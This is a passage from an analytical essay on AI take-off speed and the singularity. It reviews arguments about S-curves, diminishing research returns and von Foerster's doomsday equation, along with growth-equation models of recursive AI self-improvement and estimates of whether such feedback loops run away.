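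Christiano proposed calling a take-off slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the 3 percent annual growth he took as normal, doubling takes about 23 years, so even his slow take-off would be far faster than any past growth in the world economy.

He also answered the chimpanzee comparison. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to build a civilisation was almost a side effect. A quantity that nobody is trying to improve can jump suddenly when something else changes. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they would make the equivalent of a chimpanzee as useful as possible long before they built the equivalent of a human.

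Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this in an online discussion. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse system usually comes first but denied that its effects are only slightly smaller. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but those prototypes did not fly 80 percent slower. An almost critical nuclear pile existed in Chicago an hour before the critical one. Chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment. He argued that even if evolution was not selecting for civilisation, it showed that a small change in design can open up a huge range of abilities at once.

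Yudkowsky also pointed to the huge difference between a multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. One initial improvement eventually leads to a total of 1,000 improvements in the first case and to an unlimited number in the second. But the totals diverge slowly at first. After 100 rounds, they are about 95 and 105. If a round means designing and training a new AI system and takes six months, this gap of about 10 percent would take 50 years to appear. If a round takes a second, it would take less than two minutes. Yudkowsky's example therefore supports a sudden change only if the rounds are short or the factor keeps rising.

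Christiano himself pictured people and AI systems improving AI together. He expected machines to take over most of this work when they became about as fast at it as people, which would be when AI was taking roughly a year to double its impact. He asked why they should overtake people only once they could double their ability in ten seconds. After AI first doubled the speed of the whole field, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. This is still a runaway that accelerates faster than any exponential, but it begins at a pace people can follow. However, he thought a hard take-off was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing.

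Gradual change can still be too fast to handle. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such change to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the article discusses, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He estimated that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

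Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to cross critical thresholds, but their main argument does not depend on a fast take-off. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, they write that their prediction of human extinction requires only that AIs keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people. They think the speed of this progress matters little to the outcome. However, they argue for acting early because a sudden jump is possible, and people who wait until AI is slightly better than every human at everything may have very little time left.

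## The view that progress levels off first

If progress levels off too early, it will never reach the threshold for a singularity. Some sceptics argue that technological growth always flattens out, and that people have mistaken the early part of the curve for an endless exponential. Others expect progress to continue, but think each step will require so much more effort than the last that self-improving machines could not get far ahead of us.

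### Exponentials that become S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that technological progress will level off because all natural growth is logistic. He compares technology to rabbits in a fenced field, which multiply in proportion to both their number and the space left.

The early part of an S-curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. When the curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential it initially matched is higher by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*). At 1 percent of the ceiling, the exponential is only about 1 percent higher. At 13 percent it is 15 percent higher, and at the halfway point it is twice as high. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 percent. So if growth is only now starting to fall visibly short of an exponential, the ceiling should be about seven times the present level.

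Modis uses this to estimate how much growth remains after Kurzweil's "knee". He agrees that an exponential has no knee, so he takes the word to mean the moment when growth begins to affect society seriously. He thinks this cannot happen until a process reaches about 10 percent of its final size, because before then it is as fragile as a tree seedling that a rabbit might eat. For American oil production, the number of transistors on a chip and world population, he places the knee between 7 and 13 percent of the ceiling. That leaves at most a fourteenfold increase, which he considers too little to cause alarm.

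The 10 percent rule is the weak step in this argument. A curve that still looks exponential could level off at seven times its present level or at a million times. Modis excludes the higher figure only by asserting that a process so far from its ceiling could not yet matter. Computers already mattered a great deal in the 1980s, and computing power per dollar has grown far more than fourteenfold since. A fourteenfold increase is also not obviously harmless, since the human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

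Kurzweil responded that engineers switch to a new method whenever an old one stalls. Modis replies that a series of small S-curves can add up to a large one, which also flattens. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until there were none left to find. He also suggests that the small curves last longest in the middle of the large one and get shorter towards the end, so their lengths show how far the large curve has progressed. Microsoft took longer to replace Windows XP than any other version, and later versions had shorter lives, so Modis concluded that Windows was more than two-thirds exhausted. But Windows 10, released in 2015, went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP had.

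### How the predicted ceilings turned out

Modis also forecast that chips had at most three doublings left, an eightfold increase. Nvidia's largest graphics chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012. Its largest in 2024 had 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, and even a single piece had about fifteen times as many as the 2012 chip. Doubling every two years would have given a 64-fold increase, so growth did slow, as Modis predicted, but it went past the limit he set.

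His forecasts for the internet were less accurate. He thought use had reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72 percent of people, and would not rise much above 67 percent in the European Union. In the rest of the world, he expected it to level off for the time being at 33 percent. More than nine in ten Americans and Europeans now use the internet, and about three-quarters of all people did by 2025. American oil production, his main example of a process nearing its ceiling, also recovered. Drillers learned to extract oil from shale, and annual production doubled between 2012 and 2024. This is the kind of switch to a new method that Kurzweil had in mind.

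These failures all occurred because the early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling, so small errors in the data produce enormous errors in the forecast. In Modis's own work on population, for example, an S-curve fitted to the years from 1900 to 2009 levels off at no more than about 10 billion people. One fitted to the past two thousand years levels off at 1.75 trillion, although Modis warns that this figure is very uncertain.

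Modis also collected the lists of milestones that Kurzweil used to show accelerating change. He says only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent and one of the others consisted of his own guesses. An exponential fitted to the combined milestones put the next one in 2009, with others following faster and faster until change became infinite in about 2023. An S-curve put the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. By 2012 Modis could see no candidate for the 2009 milestone, which counted against the exponential. If AI is the next milestone after the internet, it came later than the exponential predicted but earlier than the S-curve predicted.

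### Exponential effort and steady results

Another group of sceptics makes an argument that does not depend on where the ceiling is. Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out his doubts in a series of posts on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, beginning with *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* (2018). In the second post, he pointed out that computing power had improved about ten-billion-fold without fundamentally changing human existence. People had to turn that power into things they valued, such as better health, and each doubling produced only a little more of those things.

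His main example was chess. Players are rated on the Elo scale, where someone rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 percent against them. The ratings of the best chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially.

Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that each tenfold increase in a machine's intelligence added only a fixed amount to its design performance. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it reaches roughly *T* log *T* after a time *T*. Between *T* = 10 and *T* = 100, it would grow twentyfold, compared with tenfold under steady growth. The machine would keep improving itself, but there would be no explosion. Felten could not show that machine design works this way, though he found it very plausible. He argued that Good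 was not justified in calling an explosion unquestionable, and that believers in a singularity had to explain why design would not have diminishing returns.

The philosopher David Thorstad took up this argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He pointed to evidence that exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains in several fields, including chess, Go and weather forecasting. He also drew on work by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, who found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The steady exponential growth described by Moore's law therefore depended on companies hiring more and more researchers. Thorstad argued that predicting rapid growth over many generations of machines is an extraordinary claim, and that a few suggestive arguments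 are not enough to support it.

The AI researcher François Chollet had said much the same about science as a whole. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he observed that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold in 50 years, but physics had arguably advanced less between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He thought the first people to enter a field make the easy discoveries and leave the hard ones for those who come later.

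Chollet tested the idea with a small simulation of 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and cost. Each researcher in turn had the same budget to spend on them. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded from this that science gets exponentially harder. But in an exponential decline, the score would fall by the same percentage each time, and here it fell by 61 percent and then by 21 percent.

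He then imagined an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next. He assumed that every discovery is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, so the AI's total knowledge and speed both approach limits. As the discoveries shrink, progress slows almost to nothing, "like that of a frustrated grad student". This slowdown follows from the assumption, just as Chalmers's series of improvements stalls if each gain is half the last. Chollet acknowledged that progress might look exponential at first if enough big discoveries remained. The dispute is therefore about how many big discoveries remain, which cannot be determined from his model.

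### What a chess rating measures

The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that the steady rise in Elo ratings in the chess example could be called exponential progress just as well as linear, because an Elo rating is the logarithm of playing strength.

The rating formula shows why. Suppose we measure two players' relative strength by the ratio of the points they should expect to score against each other. A lead of 400 rating points means a ratio of 10 to 1, a lead of 800 means 100 to 1, and so on, so gaining about 120 rating points doubles a player's strength. A program that gains 40 rating points every year therefore doubles in strength about every three years, which is exponential growth.

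Ord's observation weakens much of the argument from Felten's graph, but it does not show that progress in machine design will keep accelerating. Felten thought Elo was the natural measure of chess skill. Elo is convenient, but people could measure chess skill on other scales. To settle whether self-improvement would accelerate, researchers would need to know how much sooner a better designer could produce the next one. They could measure that in months, whatever scale they used for intelligence.

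The chess record also shows that progress can cross a threshold without accelerating. Computers' ratings rose steadily, and that was enough for Deep Blue to beat Kasparov in 1997. A program that climbs from 800 rating points below the champion to 800 above goes from winning about 1 percent of the available points to about 99 percent. Even if Felten is right that there will be no explosion, machines could still become far better than people at designing machines.

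### The slowest task

Machines might become superhuman at most tasks and still have little effect on the overall pace of progress. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued that growth is limited by work that is essential but hard to improve. Charles Jones calls such tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Farming became far more productive over the past two centuries, but this did not cause explosive growth in the whole economy. Food became cheap, people spent a smaller share of their income on it, and growth came to depend on the rest of the economy.

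If every step of a research project has to wait for the one before, and AI makes 90 percent of the work instantaneous while the other 10 percent takes as long as before, the project goes ten times faster, however clever the AI is. A two-year trial of a drug in patients still takes two years, even if software designed the drug in an afternoon.

This is a strong objection to forecasts that treat progress in software as progress in everything. But the same arithmetic supports the possibility of sudden change. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work, the project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*), the same formula as for a chain reaction approaching its critical point. So even if automation advances steadily, most of the acceleration comes at the end. Aghion and his co-authors accepted that complete automation could produce runaway growth in their models.

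The main question is whether some essential tasks will stay slow. People can sometimes avoid a slow step, for example by replacing an experiment with a simulation. Where they cannot, weak links may put a firm limit on the speed of progress, but that limit could be high. A world economy growing at 3 percent a year takes 78 years to become ten times larger. Growing that much in a decade would be a drastic change, even though growth would remain finite.

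### Friday, 13 November 2026

Felten also wrote in 2018 that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that human population had. Its annual growth rate rose from 0.001 percent to 0.01 percent, then to 0.1 percent and 1 percent. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois had described this acceleration with an equation in which the population becomes infinite on a date that has now passed.

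In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Mora and Amiot started from the standard model of animal populations, in which crowding slows growth. They suggested that people are different because they can communicate and work together. A larger population might then be better at overcoming famine and disease, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

They tested this on 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The best fit was

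*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / *τ*⁰·⁹⁹,

where *N* is the number of people and *τ* is the number of years left until "doomsday". Because the exponent is so close to 1, halving the time left doubles the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. The authors calculated that Napoleon could have used the same method to predict doomsday to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

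The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. The decimal corresponds to mid-November, and von Foerster's birthday was 13 November. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) that the exact day was a joke.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
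|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 |

The equation fit population growth surprisingly well for three decades. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that population was still above the equation's curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. A month before that date, there were about 8.3 billion people, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s, according to Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* (2026).

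Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, around the time the paper came out. By 1980 the formula required growth of more than 2 percent a year, and rising, while actual growth was about 1.8 percent and falling. The population totals still matched the formula fairly well because they had started out ahead of its curve. Anyone who checked only the totals would have trusted the formula for more than a decade after growth began to slow.

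Cohen was unfair to the paper when he told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his students wrote that people could control their own numbers instead of waiting for an outside force to stop them. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", modelled on a thermostat, and said that the birth rate would have to fall by about half, which it has since done. The complexity researcher Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, remembers the forecast as tongue-in-cheek. In Rocha (2026), *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, he explains that the forecast was meant to show how hopeless it is to extend a fixed model into the future, and to persuade people to act.

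The historian Alan MacEachern comes to a similar view in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026). Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and he thought humanity had to control births deliberately because it was so good at escaping famine and disease. But most of the fall in births happened without a worldwide plan. Modis attributes it mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than raise more children. Population therefore supports his claim that runaway trends end, but this one ended because billions of people privately chose to have fewer children while there was still food for more, not because they had filled the field like the rabbits.

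### The longer record

Later researchers asked whether the acceleration was real and why it stopped. Michael Kremer's 1993 paper, which set out his model of population and invention, extended the population record back to one million BC. He found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with population until recent decades, as the model implies.

Kremer also found a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small Flinders Island from the Old World. If more people produce more inventions, the largest of these regions should have advanced fastest. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. This matches the prediction, although there are only five cases and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

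Ancient population figures are also mostly educated guesses, and growth seems to have been faster in the last few thousand years BC than in the first thousand years AD, which a single smooth hyperbola cannot reproduce. David Roodman tried to allow for such irregularities in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) by fitting a model with random shocks to estimates of world economic output since 10,000 BC. Its central projection reached infinity in 2047. Roodman, who did not expect infinite output, took the result as a sign that the model left out something important, such as the natural resources that growth uses up, and that the world economy may be less stable than its recent steady growth suggests.

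In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a different curve to much the same history, with periods of roughly constant exponential growth separated by fairly abrupt jumps. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 900 years or so under farming, and about every 15 years under industry. If another jump sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double every few weeks or months.

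Hanson's account bears on whether a singularity needs exponential growth because, in his reading, growth was exponential between the great transitions and each transition departed from it. But two transitions are very few to base a pattern on, and nothing in the record shows that a third must come.

Christiano conceded in his comment that output has grown only about exponentially since 1950, and that technology and resources will eventually set limits. He thought the useful question was whether those limits are already close, or whether growth could first reach 10 or 100 percent a year. In *1960: The year the singularity was cancelled* (2019), the essayist Scott Alexander suggested a reason why growth might reach such rates. He argued that the old loop failed because extra wealth stopped leading to extra people, and so to extra researchers. AI could restore the connection if money could buy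 artificial researchers. The break of the 1960s would then be little guide to the future, because AI would replace the missing population growth.

### Ceilings and thresholds

Progress in AI has made some of the sceptics' claims out of date. In 2012 Chollet wrote that AI had followed slow, noticeably linear growth since the 1950s. Modis expected people to lose interest in ever greater computing power, much as drivers had stopped wanting faster cars, but AI companies now buy as much computing power as they can. By late 2026, AI systems were producing original mathematics and doing part of the research needed to build their successors, so sceptics can no longer argue that AI will level off before it can contribute to science.

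The claim about diminishing returns has held up better. Companies achieved these results while enormously increasing their spending, which is compatible with the view that each further step costs more than the last. But the steps could still remain affordable, and AI could make them cheaper.

The effect of a ceiling depends on how high it is. Suppose again that a machine's ability starts at 1, initially doubles about every five years, and changes human affairs drastically when it reaches 100. The table shows when it reaches 100 if growth follows an S-curve.

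| Ceiling | Year in which ability reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| None (exponential growth) | 33 |
| 1,000 | 34 |
| 200 | 38 |
| 110 | 50 |
| 90 | Never |

A ceiling at ten times the threshold delays the event by less than a year. Even a ceiling only 10 percent above the threshold delays it by about 17 years, which would be valuable but would not prevent it. A ceiling just below the threshold does prevent it. Nobody knows where the ceiling or the threshold is for AI, and the record of forecasts like Modis's suggests that fitting curves will not reveal the ceiling in time.

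Physical limits rule out infinite intelligence, and so a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. They also rule out any transition that requires more ability than they allow. But levelling off later does not undo the changes that progress has already caused. Kurzweil's lily pads also follow an S-curve, and the fish have died by the time the pads reach the edge of the lake and stop spreading.

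## What a feedback loop must do to run away

A ceiling limits how far progress can go, but whether progress explodes before reaching it depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. Economists and AI researchers usually describe this with one equation, in which exponential growth is the boundary between loops whose growth rate gradually falls and loops that run away.

### The growth equation

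Let *A* be the capability of AI on some scale, and *t* the time in years. The standard model is

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ.

The left-hand side is the speed at which capability rises. The letter *k*, which earlier stood for the multiplication factor, is here a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent *p* gives the strength of the feedback. When capability doubles, progress becomes 2ᵖ times as fast. If *p* is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and growth is linear. If *p* is 1, doubling capability doubles the speed, and growth is exponential.

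The time it takes to reach any level is the sum of the times for all the small steps on the way. A step of size d*A* takes d*A*/(*kA*ᵖ) years. Adding these up from a starting capability of 1 gives

*t* = (*A*¹⁻ᵖ − 1) / (*k*(1 − *p*)),

or *t* = ln *A* / *k* when *p* is exactly 1. If *p* is above 1, *A*¹⁻ᵖ shrinks towards zero as capability grows, so the total never exceeds 1/(*k*(*p* − 1)) years. Capability passes every finite level before that date, which makes the growth hyperbolic.

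Here are the results when *k* is 0.1, so that capability always starts out growing at 10 percent a year.

| *p* | Time each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Reaches 100 in year | Reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 990 | Never |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long | 180 | Never |
| 0.9 | 1.07 times as long | 58 | Never |
| 1 | The same | 46 | Never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 37 | Year 100 |
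| 2 | Half as long | 9.9 | Year 10 |

Below the boundary, each doubling takes longer than the last, but capability still reaches 100. Crossing the boundary changes the mathematics more than it changes when capability reaches that level. Raising *p* from 0.9 to 1.1 makes capability become infinite in year 100 instead of staying finite for ever, but it moves the date when capability reaches 100 only from year 58 to year 37.

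### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent estimates of the feedback build on a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. In this model, two things hold research back. People who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts, so twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. Ideas also get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from the data used to train AI, an easy gain that developers have already used up. If *L* is the number of researchers, Jones's equation is

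d*A*/d*t* = *cL*ˢ*A*¹⁻ʰ,

where *c* is a constant, *s* is at most 1 and is lower when there is more duplication, and *h* is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. (Economists usually write λ and β for *s* and *h*.)

With a fixed number of human researchers, *p* is 1 − *h*, which is below 1. If *s* is 0.6 and *h* is 0.5, then *p* is 0.5, and capability takes 180 years to reach 100 in the example above.

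Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how AI can raise the exponent. Once AI can do the research, the size of the workforce is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. Let *A* stand for that efficiency, and keep the number of computers fixed. Doubling *A* now also doubles the research workforce, which adds *s* to the exponent:

*p* = 1 + *s* − *h*.

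In the example, *p* rises from 0.5 to 1.1, and the wait falls from 180 years to 37. Ideas are just as hard to find as before, but each one now adds researchers. Growth is super-exponential whenever *s* is greater than *h*.

In a 2025 paper, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used the ratio *r* = *s*/*h*, which they called the returns to software research. It is roughly the number of times AI's efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The threshold is 1, as with a multiplication factor, and above it each doubling of the workforce leads to more than one further doubling. When *r* is below 1, growth is slower than exponential but continues, because the existing researchers keep working.

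Ord writes *r* for the exponent called *p* here, which is easy to confuse with the *r* in *p* = 1 + *h*(*r* − 1). The *r* in this formula determines which side of the boundary a loop is on, but how far past it the loop is also depends on *h*. An *r* of 1.2 gives a *p* of 1.1 if *h* is 0.5, and 1.05 if *h* is 0.25. In the example, that difference moves the infinite date from year 100 to year 200.

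### Estimates close to the boundary

Researchers can estimate *r* without knowing *s* and *h* separately. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of *A* is *cL*ˢ/*A*ʰ, which stays constant only if *A* grows *r* times as fast as *L*. So if AI software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that range from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of AI. It also cites a later calculation by Davidson and Tom Houlden, who adjusted for other kinds of progress and arrived at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If *h* is 0.5, that range puts *p* between 0.7 and 2.3. Capability in the example would then reach 100 in about year 99 at the low end and before year 8 at the high end. The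 paper estimates about a 50 percent chance that fully automated software research would keep accelerating without more or better chips.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the return at about 1. They assume that the efficiency of AI software tripled each year, while research staff and the computing power for experiments also roughly tripled. They also had to estimate how much today's AI adds to the research, because people still do much of it.

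Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, to estimate whether the loop could sustain its own acceleration. By their figures, tripling efficiency raises a model's score by about 7 points. If each point made research about 15 percent more productive, 7 points would roughly triple research effort, enough to produce the next tripling of efficiency. The actual gain since coding agents arrived appears to be about 9 percent per point, which not quite doubles research effort over 7 points. They concluded that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration, though it seemed to be strengthening.

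This result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has improved. The paper also lists an estimate of tenfold a year. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the return would be 2.1 instead of 1. The gain needed per point would then fall from 15 percent to about 7 percent, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough.

### More copies and better ones

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, finds this implausible. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI could replace a brilliant one.

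Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. One is in efficiency, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do on tasks that AI has mastered. The other is in the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to run away. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people eventually limit the pace of research. If AI only learns to do more tasks, the same computers have to cover all of them, so the AI workforce doesn't grow.

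This is a version of the weak-link argument, in which research gets at most ten times faster if AI does 90 percent of the work instantly. But that limit assumes that extra work on one task can't make up for a shortage on another. If all human researchers move to the remaining 10 percent, and tasks can replace one another to the degree Tadepalli assumes, research can go about 370 times faster.

Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks AI can do and 1.07 for efficiency, and the lower figure decides the outcome. The efficiency estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew each input at random from its plausible range, a runaway occurred in 49 percent of cases. It occurred in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations therefore show that researchers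 most need to measure the speed of efficiency gains, but they do little to settle whether a runaway is likely.

### Whether scarce computers block the loop

AI research also involves experiments, which need chips as well as researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing used for experiments.

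If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by planning fewer and better experiments, the loop can continue. If they can't, adding more researchers helps little, because they lack the chips to run more experiments. In the extreme case, AI labour adds nothing to the exponent, and *p* falls back to 1 − *h*.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which of these is closer to the truth. In their baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop the loop. In their second model, which allows for the growing demands of experiments on the largest AI systems, one can hardly replace the other. They warned that the data on computing power and wages were limited. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

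A chip shortage is also less of an obstacle if AI helps to supply more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe two further loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. They estimate that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research has led to roughly five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys, although increasing only the research effort from AI would lead to fewer. They think the chance of accelerating progress rises from about 50 percent for software alone to 75 percent when chip design is added and 90 percent when chip production is added too, provided that nothing like regulation or war interferes.

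Money can also close the loop, because better AI earns more, and its owners can spend the proceeds on research and chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these economic effects with the way advances in one field help research in others. In its model, growth explodes if the combined feedback outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In one simulation, AI took over all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields, and the model reached a singularity within six years.

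These additional loops make a runaway more likely, but they are slower. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, training a leading AI model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building a new factory takes years. An equation like Jones's omits these delays, so every improvement starts to speed up research immediately.

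### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Super-exponential growth does not have to become infinite. In the standard equation it always does, because any *p* above 1 produces both, but Ord shows that this comes from assuming that the speed of progress is a power of *A*. The speed could depend on *A* in some other way, as in Felten's example, where it was proportional to the logarithm of intelligence.

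Whatever the relationship between speed and *A*, the time to reach infinity is the sum of the times for all the steps, and growth is singular only if that sum is finite. If the speed is proportional to *A* log *A*, the percentage growth rate keeps climbing because the speed rises faster than *A*, but the sum is infinite. *A* then grows as a double exponential, like the one Kurzweil fitted to the history of computing.

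Ord gives a plausible way for this to happen. *A* could be the number of AI researchers, each of whom becomes slightly more productive as the population grows because they learn from one another. If each one's output is proportional to the logarithm of the population, their total output is proportional to *A* log *A*. In equations with continuous progress, however, such cases fall within a narrow range, because growth becomes singular if the logarithm is raised to a power even slightly above 1.

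A rising growth rate is not enough to show that a singularity is coming. If AI capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the pattern continued, capability would eventually overtake every exponential but still be finite on every date.

### Why singular growth needs ever shorter rounds

The range between exponential and singular growth becomes much wider once the equation includes the time each round of improvement takes. A company designs and trains one model, then uses it to help build the next. Capability therefore rises in steps, and the length of each step is the generation time.

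In the example with a *p* of 2, capability became infinite in year 10. If each improvement instead takes a full year to come into use, capability rises once a year by 0.1*A*². Starting at 1, it reaches only about 6 after ten rounds, but 58 after 13, about 400 after 14, and about 16,000 after 15. It never becomes infinite, but it still passes 100, about four years later than in the continuous model.

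Ord proves exactly when growth in steps becomes singular. Let *T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃ and so on be the lengths of successive rounds. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite;
- capability grows without bound as the number of rounds increases.

If the rounds take infinitely long in total, only finitely many can finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability never exceeds some bound, no number of rounds can make it infinite. But if the total time is finite and capability has no bound, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and capability passes every level before then.

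A loop that fails one condition can't make up for it by doing better on the other. Ord compares two examples, given here in years by assuming the first round takes one year. In one loop, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years, and each round multiplies capability by 2ᴬ. The total time is infinite, so this loop has no singularity. In the other, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years and adds only 1/*n* to capability. The total time is about 100.6 years, at which point capability becomes infinite.

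If both start at 1, the first loop, which has no singularity, passes 100 after three rounds, in less than two years. The second, which has one, takes about 63 years. Asking only whether AI's growth is singular could therefore badly mislead someone who wants to know when AI will transform human affairs.

### Solomonoff's four years

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop with shrinking generation times in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Solomonoff considered what would happen if AI systems running on those computers took over the work of making them faster. Each doubling in speed would also double the speed of the researchers, halving the time until the next. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and so on. The total is

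2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed need not grow exponentially from one generation to the next. Suppose the first generation again takes two years. If the *n*th generation works *n*² times as fast as the first, all the generations together take about 3.3 years. If it works only *n* times as fast, the total has no limit, and a million generations take about 29 years. Speed that grows only slightly faster than *n* can therefore be enough for a singularity, as long as improvement continues for ever and shortens every round.

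Neither Solomonoff's example nor Moravec's allows for a minimum generation time. Ord thinks developers are very unlikely to be able to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades, and finding a better way to train models might take months. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves.

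Suppose no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, for a total of 46.5 months. The sixth would take about three weeks without the limit, but instead it takes a month, as does every later doubling. From then on growth is exponential, with speed increasing about 4,000-fold each year. The table shows the effect of different minimum times.

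| Shortest possible round | Months until speed is 128 times higher | Months until it is about a billion times higher |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 47.6 | Just under 48 |
| 1 month | 48.5 | 71.5 |
| 3 months | 54 | 123 |
| 6 months | 66 | 204 |

Any minimum time per round rules out a singularity, but how much it delays progress depends on its length. A one-month minimum delays a 128-fold increase by less than a month and a billionfold increase by nearly two years. With a three-month minimum, roughly the time it takes to train a leading model now, the billionfold increase takes more than ten years instead of four. These figures assume that every round doubles the speed, even though ideas get harder to find and chips approach physical limits.

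Ord expects an intelligence explosion to have several phases if each round keeps improving capability by a constant percentage. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth at the familiar pace. As AI takes over their work, the rounds get shorter and growth becomes super-exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, which finally flattens as capability approaches a ceiling. Growth is thus exponential before and after the transition, as in Hanson's history of the world economy, but super-exponential during it.

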